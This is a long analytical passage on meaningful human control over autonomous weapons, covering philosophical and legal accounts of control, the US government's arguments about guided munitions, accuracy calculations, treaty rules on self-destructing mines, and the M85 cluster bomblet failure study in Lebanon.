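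The example of the reflexive operator is a weaker objection to the idea of meaningful human control than the United States implies. Roff and Moyes use nearly the same example to explain what the word "meaningful" is for. One of their two starting premises is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicated it, without clarity or awareness, does not have human control in a substantive sense. The United States holds that such an operator has control without judgment, but it agrees with Roff and Moyes that the operator is doing too little.

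Heather Roff later wrote in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that the American standard and meaningful human control are "essentially saying the same thing". Both, for instance, place legal duties on people and not on weapons. Her conclusion seems hasty given her paper with Moyes, which calls for human legal judgment on every attack and the potential for timely intervention. The American standard sets neither requirement. Still, neither term belongs to a fixed camp. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control of artificial intelligence by the Department of Defense itself.

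Some lawyers would give up more human control than the United States would. In its paper, the United States insists that the commander must make the legal judgments that IHL requires. Jensen argues that the rules on precautions do not require human judgment in targeting decisions. They require an analysis, which in his view weapons might one day perform as well as people or better. That would give up human control over the decision in return for better effects. The ICRC, which Jensen quotes, holds that combatants must make these judgments themselves and that any AI system used in an attack must enable them to do so.

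### Responding to reasons and tracing back to a person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to explain what makes control meaningful by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a phobia of going outside may see the reason to rescue a neighbour but be unable to act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and they set two conditions for it.

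The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. They test this by considering what would happen if things were different, an approach they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system must detect children at the target if there are any, and report none if there are none. Both requirements are necessary, since a detector that always reports "no children" would meet the second but not the first. The system's behaviour must also change if the people's reasons change.

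The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to react in time but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander who cannot influence a weapon after launch can be responsible for launching it.

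Tracing can fail even if nobody is obviously careless. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits well but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is not under meaningful human control, because no individual both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

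Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack just before it happens. But the two philosophers reject a proposal that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures, because a commander could follow them all and still misjudge the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it could obey the law in that battlespace and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. In 2018 they thought that robotic systems attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would not meet their conditions, but that future weapons with a high level of autonomy might.

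A weapon can pass the test and still be used to commit a crime. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what the commander wants, both conditions hold and it is clear who committed the crime.

The account requires a response to the "relevant" reasons but does not say whether those are the commander's, the designers' or the legislators'. Two governments could therefore accept the theory and still disagree about the same weapon. If the commander's reasons are the relevant ones, tracking comes close to the American idea of carrying out the commander's intent. But if the relevant reasons are those behind IHL, a weapon that carries out an unlawful order fails the tracking condition.

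### Control, reliability and luck

One objection to judging control by effects is that a good result might be luck. If a tank happens to drive under an unguided shell, the commander gets the desired effect without having controlled it. A reliable machine might also produce a good result that nobody could have altered, and it seems odd to say that anybody controlled such a result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer the part about luck with the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures without a mistake. The program was using the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so its correct answers had depended on the choice of pictures. A target-seeking weapon could likewise pass every trial on a range where all the large vehicles were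 tanks. To find out whether it responds to tanks in particular, testers have to vary the vehicles, the weather and the background.

Reliability is harder to tell apart from control. Suppose a seeker destroys every tank of a certain model within its search area and never touches anything else. It is perfectly reliable, but a commander can't use it to spare the tanks whose crews are surrendering. Reliability is a property of the machine, but a commander controls the effect only if a different wish would lead to a different result. Roff and Moyes similarly write that predictability and reliability help increase human control, but that such properties cannot ensure it "by themselves".

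A person can control an effect without being able to change it at the last moment. A commander who chose the target profile and the search area could have chosen others, or not fired, and so had real control, although it ended at activation. By contrast, if a minefield left behind by a previous army stops the enemy column, the commander gets exactly the effect he or she wanted but had no part in producing it. The objection is therefore right that good results do not prove control, but it doesn't show that limits set beforehand provide none. Such limits give a person control over the effect only as far as he or she could foresee the situation when setting them.

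### Control across the targeting process

Most of these arguments concern one commander and one weapon. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that this focus is mistaken. She attended military targeting courses and wargames, spoke with more than fifty practitioners, and found that armed forces control the use of force through a long process involving many people.

NATO's version has six phases. Before it begins, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, sets political objectives and approves broad sets of targets. In the first phase, the force commander turns these into military objectives and tasks. Staff identify, check and rank possible targets in the second phase, and match each one to a suitable lethal or non-lethal means in the third. The later phases include carrying out the attack and assessing its results.

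Target selection therefore happens several times, often with no weapon involved. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If so, software that sorts intelligence reports could affect human control more than a seeker in a shell does. She would rather discuss autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons. She thinks such technology could increase human control by helping people understand the situation better, or could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

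Her account fits planned campaigns best. In the case of the column behind the hill, a target list might include armoured units on the northern road, but someone or something still has to establish that the vehicle ahead belongs to one of them. The earlier decisions can also be poor. Ekelhof notes that political guidance is often vague, and quotes US Air Force doctrine, which warns that an operation can turn into "blind target servicing" when people lose sight of its objectives.

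The Dutch "wider loop" view relies on planning, and Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it too permissive. Ekelhof's research had Dutch government funding, but she finds control throughout the process and does not say that planning alone is enough. The British government took a similar view in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, in which human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" over a weapon's development and use.

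Roff and Moyes also divide control over time into three layers. Before hostilities, people can build control into design, purchasing and training. During hostilities, commanders apply the technology to particular attacks. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people accountable. Across these layers, they look for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a potential for timely intervention, and accountability. They allow that another system might have to intervene when events move too fast for a person.

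Unlike supporters of the wider loop, Roff and Moyes hold that control in one layer cannot make up for its absence in another. During hostilities, they require human control over each attack at the tactical level. A general's orders for a campaign do not count as control over the attacks that follow, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

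Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not define how large a single attack can be. It may include several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart or how long apart these can be. If a government could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack, their rule would require only one human judgment a week. They want a requirement of human control partly to prevent governments from stretching the word "attack" this way. The same uncertainty affects the air-defence gun, because its crew can be described as making one decision that night or as making no decision about any individual rocket.

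In her later piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff argues that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, not physical control. She notes that nobody has had physical control over a weapon after its release, from slings to nuclear weapons. She considers it illogical to insist on an unguided bomb that could do more harm just because a person released it.

### Who is responsible for a wrong target

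Suppose the shell the commander fired at the tank column hits a bus instead and kills the passengers. Who is responsible depends partly on which kind of control matters.

If human control means control over the weapon, the obvious person to blame is the operator. This can be unfair if the operator's only task was to press a button when a computer prompted them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a criminal case against the operator may fail, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as a causal role.

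The United States places responsibility on the people who decided to use force, whatever weapon they chose. It argues that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that the lack of manual control creates no accountability gap. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, points out that if a weapon behaves unpredictably, a court may still be unable to establish the mental element that international criminal law requires. Nobody would then be criminally liable, even though the conduct objectively amounted to an international crime. Both positions can be correct, because the commander can be responsible for having fired the shell without being guilty of a war crime against the passengers.

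McFarland's thesis also points to the developers, especially if they built the target profile badly. Ekelhof's account could bring in more people, such as the analyst who reported the column and the staff who matched a weapon to it. It describes more realistically how the attack came about, but might make it harder to identify anyone whose share was large enough to punish. The tracing condition is more useful before the attack than after it, because it requires an armed force to make sure someone understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

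Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. Roff and Moyes point out that the doctrine requires a crime and "effective control" over the subordinates who committed it. A shell cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't transfer directly to weapons. They prefer to treat the weapon as the commander's tool, and suggest that states could adapt concepts such as recklessness or dereliction of duty if this approach proves insufficient. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that armed forces use to locate mines, whose handlers can be at fault for failing to train them properly.

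*Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Designers would have to ensure that commanders can understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. A commander who met these standards and still hit the bus might have committed no crime, but would have to find out why the shell selected it as a target. A commander who fired the same kind of shell at the same road without finding out, and hit a second bus, would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have known.

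## How guidance and target-seeking sensors can carry out a commander's intent

A commander who is responsible for what a shell hits has good reason to want a shell that can correct its own errors. The United States used this idea in its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction to reject the view that automation and autonomy in weapons reduce human control. The paper noted that some people emphasize human control because they hold this view, but said that "such a view would be mistaken".

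The United States argues that a weapon's ability to act autonomously does not necessarily make people less involved in deciding how to use it. It also makes the bolder claim that "smart" weapons have "increased the degree of control that States exercise over the use of force".

### From better results to more control

The argument for the bold claim can be set out like this:

1. Military personnel use force to achieve specific effects.
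2. An unguided munition cannot correct itself after release, so wind, aiming errors and the target's movements can all keep it from having the effect they want.
3. Sensors and programming let a munition respond to some of these things after release, within limits that people set.
4. The results of using such a munition therefore match people's intentions better than the results of using an unguided one.
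5. People have more control over force when its results match their intentions better.
6. Autonomous functions can therefore give people more control over force.

The United States left two of these steps unstated. One is that an unguided munition cannot correct itself, which nobody would dispute. The other is that a better match between intention and result means more control. This is less obvious, because a result can match the intention by luck.

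The United States would reply that sensors and computers allow personnel "to set the parameters for when, where, and how force is deployed", so that different wishes lead to different results. But this works only for settings the commander can change, and engineers may already have fixed the target profile.

The bold American claim is also about states, not individual users. A state that replaces plain shells with target-seeking ones may get more of the results it wants over a whole war, even if the officer who fires them makes fewer choices than someone steering a missile. That claim could then be true even if critics are right that users decide less.

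The United States named four weapons as evidence but gave no hit rates or accident counts. A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy can matter and when it stops mattering.

### Hitting a tank that stays put

Suppose one of the tanks in the column has broken down 200 metres from the nearest house in the village. The commander wants to destroy it without damaging the village. For simplicity, assume that a shell destroys the tank if it lands within 20 metres and does nothing to it otherwise.

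Gunners describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the rounds fall. If the errors follow a normal distribution that is centred on the aim point and equally wide in every direction, the chance that a round lands within a distance R of the aim point is:

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, this gives one half, which matches the definition of CEP. If rounds miss independently, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit is about 3.32 × (CEP/R)², rounded up. Halving the CEP cuts that number to roughly a quarter.

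With a CEP of 100 metres, each shell has only about a 2.7% chance of landing within 20 metres of the tank, so the commander needs 84 shells for a 90% chance of at least one hit. On average, about 82 of the 84 miss, and about five land more than 200 metres from the tank, far enough to reach the houses if they fall in that direction.

With a CEP of 20 metres, each shell has a 50% chance of hitting, and four are enough. With a CEP of 5 metres, the first shell is almost certain to hit, and the formula gives practically no chance that it will reach the village. That estimate covers only ordinary errors. Real munitions can also break or go astray in ways that the formula leaves out.

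The American argument is very strong in this case, because the commander wanted one thing destroyed and another spared, and greater accuracy helps with both. The shell also doesn't need to recognise a tank, because it only has to reach coordinates a person supplied.

Bombing accuracy has improved since the Second World War by about as much as in the example. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1945 that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe had fallen within 1,000 feet (305 metres) of the aim point. If the formula applied, the CEP was about 540 metres, and bombers would have needed around 2,400 bombs for a 90% chance of landing one within 20 metres. The US Air Force gives a CEP of 5 metres or less for the JDAM, a GPS-guided bomb, when it receives satellite signals. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Survey counted bombs dropped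 in combat, often through cloud and under fire, whereas the Air Force figure is for the weapon in its most accurate mode.

### Hitting a tank that drives away

Now suppose the crew repair the tank and drive off at 10 metres per second just as the gunners fire. The shell takes 60 seconds to arrive, by which time the tank is 600 metres away. A shell aimed at the tank's old position will miss whether its CEP is 100 metres or 5, because a smaller CEP only makes the shell more likely to land close to that position.

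Gunners can aim ahead of a moving target, but they have to estimate its speed. If they are wrong by just 1 metre per second, they will aim 60 metres away from where the tank will be. Accuracy can then make things worse:

| CEP | Chance per round, tank stationary | Rounds for a 90% chance of a hit | Chance per round, aim point 60 metres off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 2.7% | 84 | 2.1% |
| 20 metres | 50% | 4 | 0.5% |
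| 5 metres | Over 99.9% | 1 | Practically zero |

The least accurate type of shell is now the most likely to hit the tank, because its scatter sometimes carries a shell there. It is still a poor choice for the village, because most of the shells land elsewhere.

A munition that can reach its aim point may still fail to do what the commander wanted. Accuracy is how close a munition comes to its aim point. It differs from tracking, which is keeping the aim point on a particular object as the object moves, and from discrimination, which is telling the right kind of object from the wrong kind.

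In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with GPS-guided bombs. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, but the people who chose those coordinates had meant to attack a Yugoslav military procurement office and had the wrong location for it. Better guidance could not have prevented this mistake.

A tracking missile deals with the moving tank much better than an accurate shell. Once someone has locked the missile onto the tank, it can follow the tank for the whole 600 metres, so nobody has to guess the tank's speed. The missile will follow the tank just as well if it turns out to be a captured one with friendly soldiers inside.

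A target-seeking shell needs discrimination too. Suppose it is fired at a moving tank and can search within 100 metres of its aim point. If the gunners ignore the tank's movement, the shell will search the wrong area. If they aim ahead of the tank and are off by 60 metres, the tank is still inside the search area, so the shell can correct the error and hit the target the commander intended. An unguided shell with the same error would almost certainly miss.

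But the seeker that makes the tank easier to hit also puts more objects within the shell's reach. Suppose a bus is standing 90 metres from the aim point on the other side. Fewer than one in 4,800 unguided shells with a CEP of 20 metres would land close enough to damage it. The target-seeking shell can easily reach it, so the passengers' safety depends on how well the shell can distinguish a bus from a tank.

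### Hellfire, Javelin, HARM and SMArt 155

The four weapons that the United States named in 2018 rely on these abilities to different degrees. It said that Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that human operators have identified. It said that people program the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) and the SMArt 155 artillery shell to sense categories of targets and guide themselves to those targets.

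Hellfire is a family of missiles that helicopters and drones carry. Most versions steer toward a spot of laser light, which someone has to keep on the target until the missile arrives, while another version has its own radar. The laser-guided versions correct their own course, but a person can redirect them by moving the spot. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones.

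To use a Javelin anti-tank missile, a soldier finds a vehicle through the sight, locks the missile onto it and fires. The missile then tracks the vehicle by itself. The soldier judges whether the vehicle is a legitimate target before firing, and so has a chance to notice if it is a bus.

The HARM missile homes in on signals from enemy radars. The SMArt 155 shell releases submunitions that search the ground below them for armoured vehicles. Nobody needs to have seen the vehicle that a submunition attacks.

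The record of Hellfire and Javelin can support conclusions about HARM and SMArt 155 only as far as all four do the same job. All four use sensors to correct errors after release, so Javelin's success is some evidence that machines can steer accurately toward a moving object. But suppose Javelins hit the vehicle the soldier chose in 950 of 1,000 firings. That would not show how often a Javelin would pick a tank if released over a road full of tanks and buses, because a soldier had already chosen the target in each of those firings.

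The American paper passes over this difference. It says that a projectile might "select" a target that an operator has identified or that people have programmed into it, and that neither case delegates decision-making to a machine. This is easy to accept for Javelin because the soldier decided to attack that particular vehicle. A commander who fires SMArt 155 has decided to attack armoured vehicles in an area, and the submunition determines which objects count as armoured vehicles. The commander made the general decision, but someone who thinks that control requires a decision about each vehicle would say that nobody decided to attack the particular vehicle that was hit.

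The line between these weapons also depends on how people use them. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari groups HARM with weapons that people fire at a target they have already chosen, because a crew can launch it at a specific radar. The missile then uses that radar's signal to improve its aim. He puts the Harpy loitering munition in a different group because it searches an area, compares the signals it detects with a library and attacks the source of any match. Sari adds that a homing weapon comes closer to Harpy's group if its users allow it to acquire any target of a certain class within a search area. So HARM can resemble Javelin on one mission and Harpy on another, just as a target-seeking shell can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive.

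The American paper also contains a better argument for weapons like SMArt 155, one that does not depend on Javelin. If a whole area is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, the United States considers using an autonomous weapon confined to that area analogous to firing artillery at it. People can also give a weapon sensors that detect a signature specific to military objectives, such as radio frequencies that civilian objects generally do not emit. The United States concludes that the machine does not have to make legal assessments, because people can use fairly simple automation where it is appropriate.

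This argument is strong for an isolated headquarters and for the signal of a particular military radar, but weaker for a road that civilians also use. A vehicle's heat and outline are probably less distinctive than a military radar signal, and the risk of a false match depends on what else is nearby. Compared with artillery, the seeker narrows down what an attack is likely to hit only if its search area stays within the ground that the commander could lawfully have shelled.

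Sari's article also raises a legal difference. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. A soldier with a Javelin can do this before firing. Sari argues that when a weapon searches for any member of a category, the duty applies to the specific object the weapon selects, so people cannot fully meet it when they activate the weapon. He notes that the ICRC suggests the operator must complete the verification before launch. On either view, verification is a problem for the officer firing SMArt 155 but not for the soldier with a Javelin. Sari proposes dividing the work of verification between people and the machine, and he does not conclude that every such weapon is unlawful.

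### How the American position developed

Later American statements separate the uses of autonomy more carefully than the 2018 paper did. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States set out three general scenarios and argued that the legal requirements can depend on how a commander uses an autonomous function. The first scenario in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), an American statement to the GGE, is the use of autonomous functions to carry out "more accurately and reliably" an intent to strike a specific target. The Javelin is an example of this scenario, for which the 2018 argument is strongest.

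The United States also claimed benefits beyond that case. Its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) listed ways the technology could help civilians, including automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy". Automating selection is a much larger step than automating tracking. The list also included munitions that destroy or disable themselves, which can reduce harm without selecting targets.

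In 2025 the United States submitted another paper to the GGE, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The passages Sari quotes are about what should count as an autonomous weapon, not whether autonomy increases control. The paper's description of such a weapon is close to the Pentagon's definition. It also discusses homing weapons that lock onto a target after launch, which an operator generally fires expecting them to find the intended target.

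Sari cites the paper as concluding that "it makes sense not to include them" in the definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The GGE's draft text of June 2026 similarly excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. One reason is that some delegations at the GGE's first session of 2026, by Sari's account, worried that a broad definition would cover existing homing missiles that armed forces can use lawfully.

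Excluding Javelin from a treaty about other weapons is sensible, but if Javelin is not an autonomous weapon, its success cannot count as the success of one. It still shows that an autonomous function can help carry out a commander's intent, as the United States claimed in 2018. To show the same for the weapons under negotiation, a government needs evidence from weapons that seek a class of target.

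American officials have continued to claim humanitarian benefits. In a 2025 submission on military AI, the United States cited a 2018 working paper on the subject. At the GGE's March 2025 session, the American delegation again linked the technology to greater precision and less risk to civilians. Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, wrote that others had presented arguments and data to the contrary.

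### Choosing the baseline

In 2018 the United States said that weapons with sensors and programming carry out intentions in a way "superior to weapons without such programming and sensors". This compares a target-seeking shell with an unguided one, but a commander might have other options, such as using a missile that a person steers or not attacking.

A few target-seeking shells seem much better than a barrage of 84 unguided ones. Far fewer rounds land where nobody wanted them, and the shells can adjust for some of the tanks' movement. The barrage would be better for the village only if the seeker were quite bad, for instance if it could not tell a tank from a bus.

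A missile that a person steers can correct its errors, as the target-seeking shell can, but it also allows a last human look at the target. Its operator may recognise that the vehicle on the screen is a bus, and may be able to call off the attack through a data link if the enemy does not jam it. But somebody has to be able to see the target, and the commander may have no such missile within range. If none is available, the steered missile is not a very useful baseline for judging the commander's choice, although it might be for a government deciding what to buy.

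Even the most discriminating weapon adds some risk to the bus passengers compared with not attacking, but it also prevents whatever the tanks would have done after crossing the bridge. The United States argues that if a technology advances values such as the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. This is reasonable if commanders would otherwise use a worse weapon, but not if they would otherwise hold their fire and letting the tanks pass would do little harm.

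The best baseline for judging an attack is therefore what the commander would realistically have done without the weapon. For a government deciding whether to ban a weapon, the baseline is an average over what many commanders would have done. Suppose an attack with target-seeking shells causes 2 units of expected civilian harm, a barrage causes 10, a steered missile causes 1 and holding fire causes none. If a ban would lead commanders to choose the barrage in 20% of cases, the steered missile in 40% and holding fire in the rest, the average harm would be 2.4, so the ban would increase harm. If they would instead choose the barrage in 10% of cases and the steered missile in 50%, the average would be 1.5, and the ban would reduce harm. The calculation leaves out any harm that the surviving tanks would do, which could change the answer.

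Another objection is that precise weapons might encourage more strikes. A barrage against the broken-down tank might fail IHL's proportionality test because of the houses nearby, while a single accurate shell might pass because it is expected to cause less harm. Commanders could then lawfully make some attacks they would previously have had to reject. If accurate weapons cut the average civilian harm per attack to a fifth but led commanders to attack six times as often, total civilian harm would rise by 20%.

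This could happen even if every weapon did exactly what its user intended. The state would have more control over the effects of force and would use that control to apply more force. The American argument that accuracy increases control would still hold, but that control would not necessarily make civilians safer.

Whether commanders respond this way is an empirical question, and the effect could be the opposite. In its 2020 statement, the United States listed "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense" as a possible benefit. Soldiers better protected against an incoming attack may be able to wait and identify a target before they shoot. Extra strikes might also end a war sooner, although a government that expects strikes to be cheap and precise might be more willing to start one.

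The worry that precision leads to more strikes also applies when a human operator provides the precision. A bomb that a person guides by laser can make a strike near a village seem acceptable, just as a target-seeking shell can, so anyone persuaded by this objection has as much reason to restrict the bomb as the shell.

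## Weapons built to disarm or destroy themselves

Suppose the commander mines the road to the bridge, hoping to hold up the tanks for a week. A month later, the front and the soldiers who laid the mines have moved on, and the next vehicle on the road is a bus. A timer that destroyed or disabled each mine after a week would have matched the commander's intent much better than a plain mine. It would not take a decision away from anyone, because by then nobody is in a position to make one.

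Weapons that disarm or destroy themselves are the easiest case for the American claim that autonomous functions can increase control. The timer only has to work, without distinguishing a tank from a bus, so most of the doubts about seekers don't apply to it.

### Three ways to end the danger

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the CCW. It defines three functions:

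- A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition, usually by setting off its explosive.
- A self-neutralization mechanism automatically makes the munition inoperable but leaves it where it is.
- A self-deactivating munition becomes inoperable because a part it needs, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

Self-destruction gets rid of the explosive, but the explosion can hurt anyone nearby. Neutralization and deactivation cause no explosion, but they leave behind an object that looks like a live mine. A neutralization mechanism has to act at the right moment, and if it breaks, the mine stays live. Deactivation happens by default when the battery goes flat, even if other parts are broken, so it is a good backup for a self-destruction mechanism.

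Unlike an abort command, these functions need no person or radio link once the munition is in place. People set these limits beforehand, so they give a commander more control only if they suit the plan. For example, a minefield that deactivates after 30 days is of little use to an army that still needs it on day 40.

### What three treaties require

States have demanded such functions for more than a century. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids:

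- unanchored mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
- anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss.

The one-hour limit for unanchored mines starts when human control ends, so the rule links the automatic function to that control. The convention is much less strict about anchored mines that stay in place, since states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The convention also applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never been strictly applicable in any war, although it has influenced customary law.

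Amended Protocol II sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines on land. If aircraft or artillery scatter the mines, the design must ensure that:

- no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days, once backup self-deactivation has had its effect.

Other anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless soldiers mark, fence and monitor the minefield, and either clear it before leaving or hand it to another state's forces. The main exception covers certain mines that spray fragments in one direction. Soldiers may use these without fencing for up to 72 hours if they keep civilians away. The Protocol therefore allows an automatic function to replace continued human supervision for most hand-laid mines.

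The rules for anti-vehicle mines are weaker. Scattered ones must have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and the Protocol sets no reliability percentages for them. If the commander's soldiers lay anti-tank mines on the road by hand, the Protocol doesn't require the mines to disarm or destroy themselves.

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 scattered anti-personnel mines that only just meet the limits, 1,000 have failed to destroy themselves after 30 days, and ten still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 has exploded in the meantime, deactivation must have disabled 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. A clearance team cannot tell the ten from the 990 by looking, so it has to treat all 1,000 as live. The Protocol still requires people to clear minefields, or to fence and monitor them, once active hostilities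 end.

The calculation also shows why the backup has to be independent of the self-destruct mechanism. If the backup failed in 10% of the 1,000 mines that did not destroy themselves, 100 would stay live. But all 1,000 would stay live if the fault that stopped each mine from destroying itself also disabled its backup.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It does not apply to mines. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

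- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- The design of each submunition enables it to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

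### How the United States uses these rules

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization first among five ways technology could reduce risks to civilians. It cites all three treaties. It also mentions anti-aircraft rounds that destroy themselves instead of falling to the ground, and the Army's work on .50 calibre ammunition that would break apart after a certain distance.

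The United States acknowledges that these mechanisms are not necessarily new but thinks more sophisticated ones could make many other weapons safer. It cites the Pentagon directive's time limit on engagements as an example.

In its 2019 paper, the United States went further and argued that commanders should consider these precautions for new autonomous weapons that they use like mines. The GGE has also discussed this measure. The United States suggested that a weapon could record where its own ordnance had failed to explode, which would help the people who clear it.

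The treaties are good evidence that states think some munitions should be able to disable themselves, but much weaker evidence for autonomous weapons in general. A torpedo that becomes harmless after a miss shows nothing about whether a machine can choose targets well. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that clears mines, the states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions did not exempt submunitions from the ban just because they had self-destruct mechanisms. A field study from Lebanon informed those negotiations.

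### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet released by artillery shells, 49 to a shell. It is designed to explode when it hits the ground, and if it doesn't, a backup should set it off a few seconds later. Before the 2008 treaty, many people regarded it as the most reliable bomblet of its kind. Its makers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% failed, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

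King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, checked these claims in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblets the year before. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil beneath it for duds. The researchers worked out how many shells had fallen from the parts that the shells left behind. Three sites gave them enough evidence to calculate a failure rate:

| Site | Bomblets released | Duds found | Failure rate | Duds expected at 1% |
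|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 196 at most | 19 | At least 9.6% | 2 |
| South-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% | 0.5 |
| All three | 392 at most | 42 | About 10.7% | 4 |

The sample probably overstates the average failure rate, because the researchers could choose only from places where someone had reported unexploded bomblets. But this bias can't reconcile the findings with the claimed 1% rate. If 1% of bomblets failed independently of each other, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud. Only about one in 40,000 of those shells would leave six or more, as the Bafliyah shell did. Bomblets from the same shell may share a fault, which would make such a cluster more likely, but the two sites near Aytarun had similar failure rates.

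King and colleagues' figures are also lower because they left out three other shells at Bafliyah, which opened too low or hit the ground unopened. They wanted to measure the bomblet and not the shell. Of the 147 bomblets in those shells, 43 became duds, and including them raises the failure rate at the site to a quarter. Chris Clark, who managed the United Nations clearance programme in southern Lebanon, told Inter Press Service that the M85's average failure rate there was "at least 6 percent", which is lower but still at least six times the advertised rate.

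Norwegian People's Aid reported that Norwegian test firings had produced an average failure rate just above 1%. King and colleagues think one reason for the gap is that testers fire at hard ground. The main fuze usually works there, so the backup hardly gets tested.

The backup also shares weaknesses with the main fuze. The M85's backup works only if the bomblet has armed properly, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze, so a faulty detonator or damage that prevents arming disables both. If the two instead failed for unrelated reasons, each 10% of the time, only 1% of bomblets would be left unexploded.

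The M85 still failed much less often than the older American bomblets that Israel used in far greater numbers. Those had no self-destruction mechanism, and Norwegian People's Aid estimates in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* that at least 20% of two common types fail. Self-destruction may have prevented many duds, but King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from it rather than from better design, newer stock or more careful manufacture. They also found that the mechanism made duds harder to clear, because it gave them a second way to explode. In April 2007, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden.

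The study has become relevant again because Lithuania has left the Convention on Cluster Munitions and other European states are considering leaving. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects the argument that newer safety mechanisms have solved the problem. It says that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions, and that none could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Norwegian People's Aid helped write the original study and supports the ban, so it is not neutral. But readers don't have to trust the organization to accept its point about scale. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon in 2006, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

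### Sensor-fuzed weapons in Yemen

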